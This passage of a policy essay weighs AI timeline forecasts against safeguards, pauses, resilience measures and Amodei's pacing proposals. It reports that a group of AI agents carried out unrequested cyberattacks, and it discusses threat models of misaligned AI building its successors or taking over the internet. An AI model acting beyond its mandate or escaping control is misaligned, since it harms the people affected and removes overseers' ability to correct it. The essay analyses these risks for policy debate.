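If the benefit is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 5%, and all the forecasts in the table justify starting the eight-year safeguard now. If the benefit is 8 times the cost, the threshold is 12.5%. People with medians of 10 or 15 years should then start now, while those with medians of 3 or 30 years should wait or do something else.

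Preparing early has downsides besides the money spent. People may work on the wrong problem, and a restriction may delay useful products. A false alarm can also make people ignore the next warning. In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord points out that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people have heard of *AI 2027*. If transformative AI takes until 2035, he thinks the public may have dismissed the people who warned about it, leaving them with less influence when they need it most.

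Acting too late can also deprive people of a technology's benefits. Russell gives the example of nuclear power, whose growth slowed sharply after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year as it had just before Chernobyl. On this view, people who want AI's benefits also have a reason to fund safety work.

### Preparing for many dates

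Ord argues that society should spread its efforts across the whole range of plausible dates rather than plan around one, because well-informed people still disagree. He warns officials against choosing whichever plausible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as normal just because an eruption is unlikely. Officials also can't wait for certainty, because they probably won't have it until AI is already transforming the world and only crude measures are left.

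Ord divided Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by US presidential term. It gave a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work would arrive in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Under this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

Ord wants governments and universities to do more in case AI comes soon, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members after he helped found it in 2009. AI governance was barely a field when he first heard of it ten years ago, and now has hundreds of specialists. In early 2026 he gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years,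 roughly the time a book needs to have an effect, so a book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

Long-term plans also have to suit a world different from today's. By 2035 other companies might lead the industry, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore advises long-term planners to rely less on the politicians and companies that are powerful now.

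Ord's figure for the book depends on his forecast. With a median of 3 years and the same log-normal curve as before, the chance of AI within five years is 70%, so the book is worth 30% of what it otherwise would be. To be the better choice, it would have to do more than three times as much good as a quick project. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so some books would still be worth choosing. He also accepts that work on AI safety may be worth more now, while few people are doing it.

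A portfolio works well for research and careers, because different people can prepare for different dates. It works less well for decisions that exclude each other, such as whether a country pauses AI development or continues it at full speed.

Some campaigners for a pause think people spend far too much time on timelines. In their view, a good strategy shouldn't have to change with every new model or forecast. They have seen people abandon promising projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. A project may still do some good before AI overtakes it.

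This is sensible advice for someone who reacts to every shift of a few months. But the choice between a one-year and an eight-year safeguard depends on the date, and larger changes in a forecast should affect it. Forecasts can also persuade officials who have many other problems and no particular reason to think about AI.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can put reliable numbers into an inequality like p × B > C. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or an exact model, as poker players have. Neither exists for AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude.

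They also think nobody can be sure whether some restrictions would reduce the risk or increase it. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make it easier to supervise, but a flaw in one company's model could then affect everyone who depends on it. They believe a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They want to make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

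*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, applies this approach to hacking and biological weapons. It recommends helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators find their own weaknesses, and having suppliers of synthetic biology products screen orders better. Such defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI. It argues that restricting powerful models delays misuse by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download soon catch up. Governments could control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no similar bottleneck.

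They give US encryption policy as an example of the harm a false alarm can do. The government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, because it feared that criminals would use encryption. Court rulings and executive action undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The most serious objection is that resilience mainly defends against people who misuse AI, and may not be enough against an AI that pursues its own goals and is better than people at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the claims behind the approach, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that developers can keep it safe through control alone, without giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their measures, such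 as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. The case for those measures therefore depends heavily on how soon superintelligence will arrive.

Resilience also takes time to build. A hospital can't replace its computer systems in a week, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain about how slowly the US government acts. A government that refuses to estimate probabilities still has to decide whether to prepare, and if it does nothing, it has in effect treated the risk as too small to justify preparing. Their point about the direction of the effects is harder to answer, because a more accurate date won't help if nobody knows whether a restriction makes people safer.

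People with very different forecasts can support the same policies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because fast progress makes strong defences more important. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) also found considerable agreement on policy priorities. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor said that both sides wanted transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research, and that the federal government had not yet taken concrete action on these measures.

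### Is it time to pause?

The sides disagree much more about stopping AI development. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that if a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced work. Ideally, they want the whole industry to pause and governments to then reach an international agreement.

This conclusion depends on more than the date. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to give a SAR the goals they intend, and that using a badly aligned SAR to build its own successors would be extremely dangerous. They add that China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the model itself. Someone who accepts the 2027 date could still oppose a pause because they reject one of these other claims.

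Amodei also expects very powerful AI soon. In January 2025 he said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He wants companies to slow down instead, which he calls pacing.

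Amodei (2026) also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down too early would waste time. Recalling the 2023 calls for a pause, he asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. He wrote that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models are much more informative and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

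This is a disadvantage of acting early that the asteroid comparison leaves out. But a pause also needs preparation, because governments would have to agree on limits and find ways to check that companies and other countries were keeping to them. If they start only when the extra time has become valuable, they may not be able to get it. So they could reasonably build the means to pause years before they would want to use them. Building the means gives up much less than pausing does, so a much lower probability is enough to justify it.

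Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei's plans don't go far enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful companies can make the risks very small, and calls even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially since Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives.

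### What do the proposals assume about dates?

The best-known request for the means to slow down AI development came from people inside the companies. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter later reached 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

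The letter gives no dates for AGI or anything else. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of progress outpacing people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. As in Karnofsky's argument, a modest probability is enough to justify the request. An employee who sees a 20% chance of automated AI research within three years could sign the letter as sincerely as one who sees an 80% chance.

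One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help create "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm does something very similar. The letter may have made it easier for people at AI companies to speak up, but it hasn't produced general agreement that AGI is near.

| Proposal | What it assumes about timing | What it asks for |
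|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Companies "could be close" to automating AI research | Tools that would make it possible to slow down |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A group of AI agents could do enormous damage in 6 to 12 months | Outside evaluators in every company, then coordination between companies and between countries |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR will probably arrive in 2027 | A pause, or a substantial slowdown |
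| Amodei, November 2026 | This is the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" | A law with five parts, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself |

The timeline Amodei gave in September is for a particular danger, not for AGI. That summer, a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He wrote only that this "could" happen and gave no probability.

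In November, Amodei introduced his proposals without naming a year. The first three parts of his proposed law would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept outside evaluators. These requirements would be useful on almost any timeline, and they overlap with what Narayanan and Kapoor say both sides want. The other two parts, a speed limit and a slower pace for the most advanced AI, are much easier to justify if AI will soon be able to improve itself without people. Amodei also has reason to worry about lead times. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

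### A forecast that prevents itself

The arrival of AGI, unlike an eruption, might depend on what people expect. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they called for one. If governments and companies slow down in response, the forecast will have helped to prevent SAR from arriving in 2027.

Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 at full speed and a 10% chance with a slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 10%, the overall chance of SAR is 55%. If the forecast alarms people so much that a slowdown becomes 50% likely, the overall chance falls to 35%. The 60% forecast for full speed would still be right, but anyone who quoted it as the overall chance of SAR would be 25 percentage points too high.

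A forecast can also have the opposite effect. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Telling them that AI will soon be able to do its own research could make some of them hurry, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Anthropic has already slowed down a little. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The 2027 forecasts don't fully explain these decisions, because Amodei had called for a slower pace two months before Lifland and colleagues published theirs.

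These delays could still make the forecast harder to judge. If 2027 ends without a SAR, Lifland and colleagues may say that a deliberate slowdown prevented it, and critics may reply that six weeks at one company hardly counts. Amodei has called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasters could avoid much of that argument by stating now how long a delay, and at how many companies, would count as a substantial slowdown.
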